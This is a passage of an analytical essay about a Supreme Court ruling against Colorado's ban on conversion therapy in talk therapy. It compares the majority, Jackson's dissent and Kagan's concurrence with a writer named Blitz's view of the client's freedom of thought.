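The ruling supports Blitz on values, since Colorado had chosen which views of a young client's sexuality a counselor could express. It is less favorable to the other half of his answer, because Colorado was also making a claim about health. In her dissent, which Ms. Magazine (2026) reprinted, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited a broad medical consensus that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful. The majority refused to create a general exception for speech that a state considers substandard care. Clients can still sue for malpractice, but they must prove that the therapist breached a duty and injured them, so a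 suit comes too late to prevent the first injury. Jackson warned that the decision might make talk therapy "effectively unregulatable", according to Law Dork's *Supreme Court holds that Colorado's conversion therapy ban "censors" talk therapists*.

The Court also based its decision on the counselor's right to speak, while Blitz is at least as concerned with the client's freedom to work out what she thinks. *Chiles* therefore doesn't establish the broader freedom of thought he has in mind.

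His middle position may still be viable. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote that a law regulating the content of therapy without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question", as SCOTUSblog reported. One example might be a rule requiring every counselor to ask new clients about suicidal thoughts, which would protect clients' health without prescribing values to them or their counselors.
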